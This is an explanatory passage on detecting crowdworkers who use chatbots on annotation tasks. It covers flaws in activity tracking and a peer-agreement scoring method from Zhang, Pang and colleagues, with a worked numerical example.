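Activity tracking can change how people work and make their recorded hours too low. Mercor's software pinged a contractor whom Dzieza calls Chris after a few minutes without typing, although someone reading a long source carefully may type nothing. Afraid of losing the job, Chris turned the software off while reading instructions and worked unpaid when a task ran over. The firm would then record less time than the task took, and any time limit based on those records would be too short.

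Of the 44 researchers who had seen machine-written answers, 28 cited unusual speed as a warning sign. But speed can also mean carelessness, and a tight time limit makes everyone fast. Blocking pasting to prevent chatbot use can make the remaining cases harder to find, because researchers can no longer use pasted text as a clue.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to check labels for chatbot use when the correct answers are unknown. Tools that detect machine-written text can't check a click on "Response A", because it contains no text. In the proposed method, the developer has a chatbot judge the same items as the annotators, then groups the items by the chatbot's answer. Within each group, an annotator's score is how often they agree with a colleague on the same item, minus how often their answer on one item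 matches the colleague's answer on a different item.

Suppose the chatbot chose response A in 100 comparisons. Ana and Ben each chose A in 60 of them and agreed on 80. If we take Ana's answer to one comparison and Ben's answer to another, they match about 52% of the time, so Ana scores 0.80 − 0.52, or 0.28. Cal copied the chatbot and chose A every time. His answers match Ben's 60% of the time, whether we take their answers to the same comparison or to different ones, so he scores 0.

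Zhang and colleagues tested the method by adding simulated cheats to real datasets, and it was more robust than the alternatives they tried. It is suited to detecting people who copy some of their answers or click at random. Someone who forms an opinion and then adjusts it after asking a chatbot is much harder to detect. The evidence is also strongest when the developer uses the same chatbot as the annotator, but the developer may not know which one the annotator used. An honest annotator whose preferences have little in common with anyone else's could score as low as Cal.
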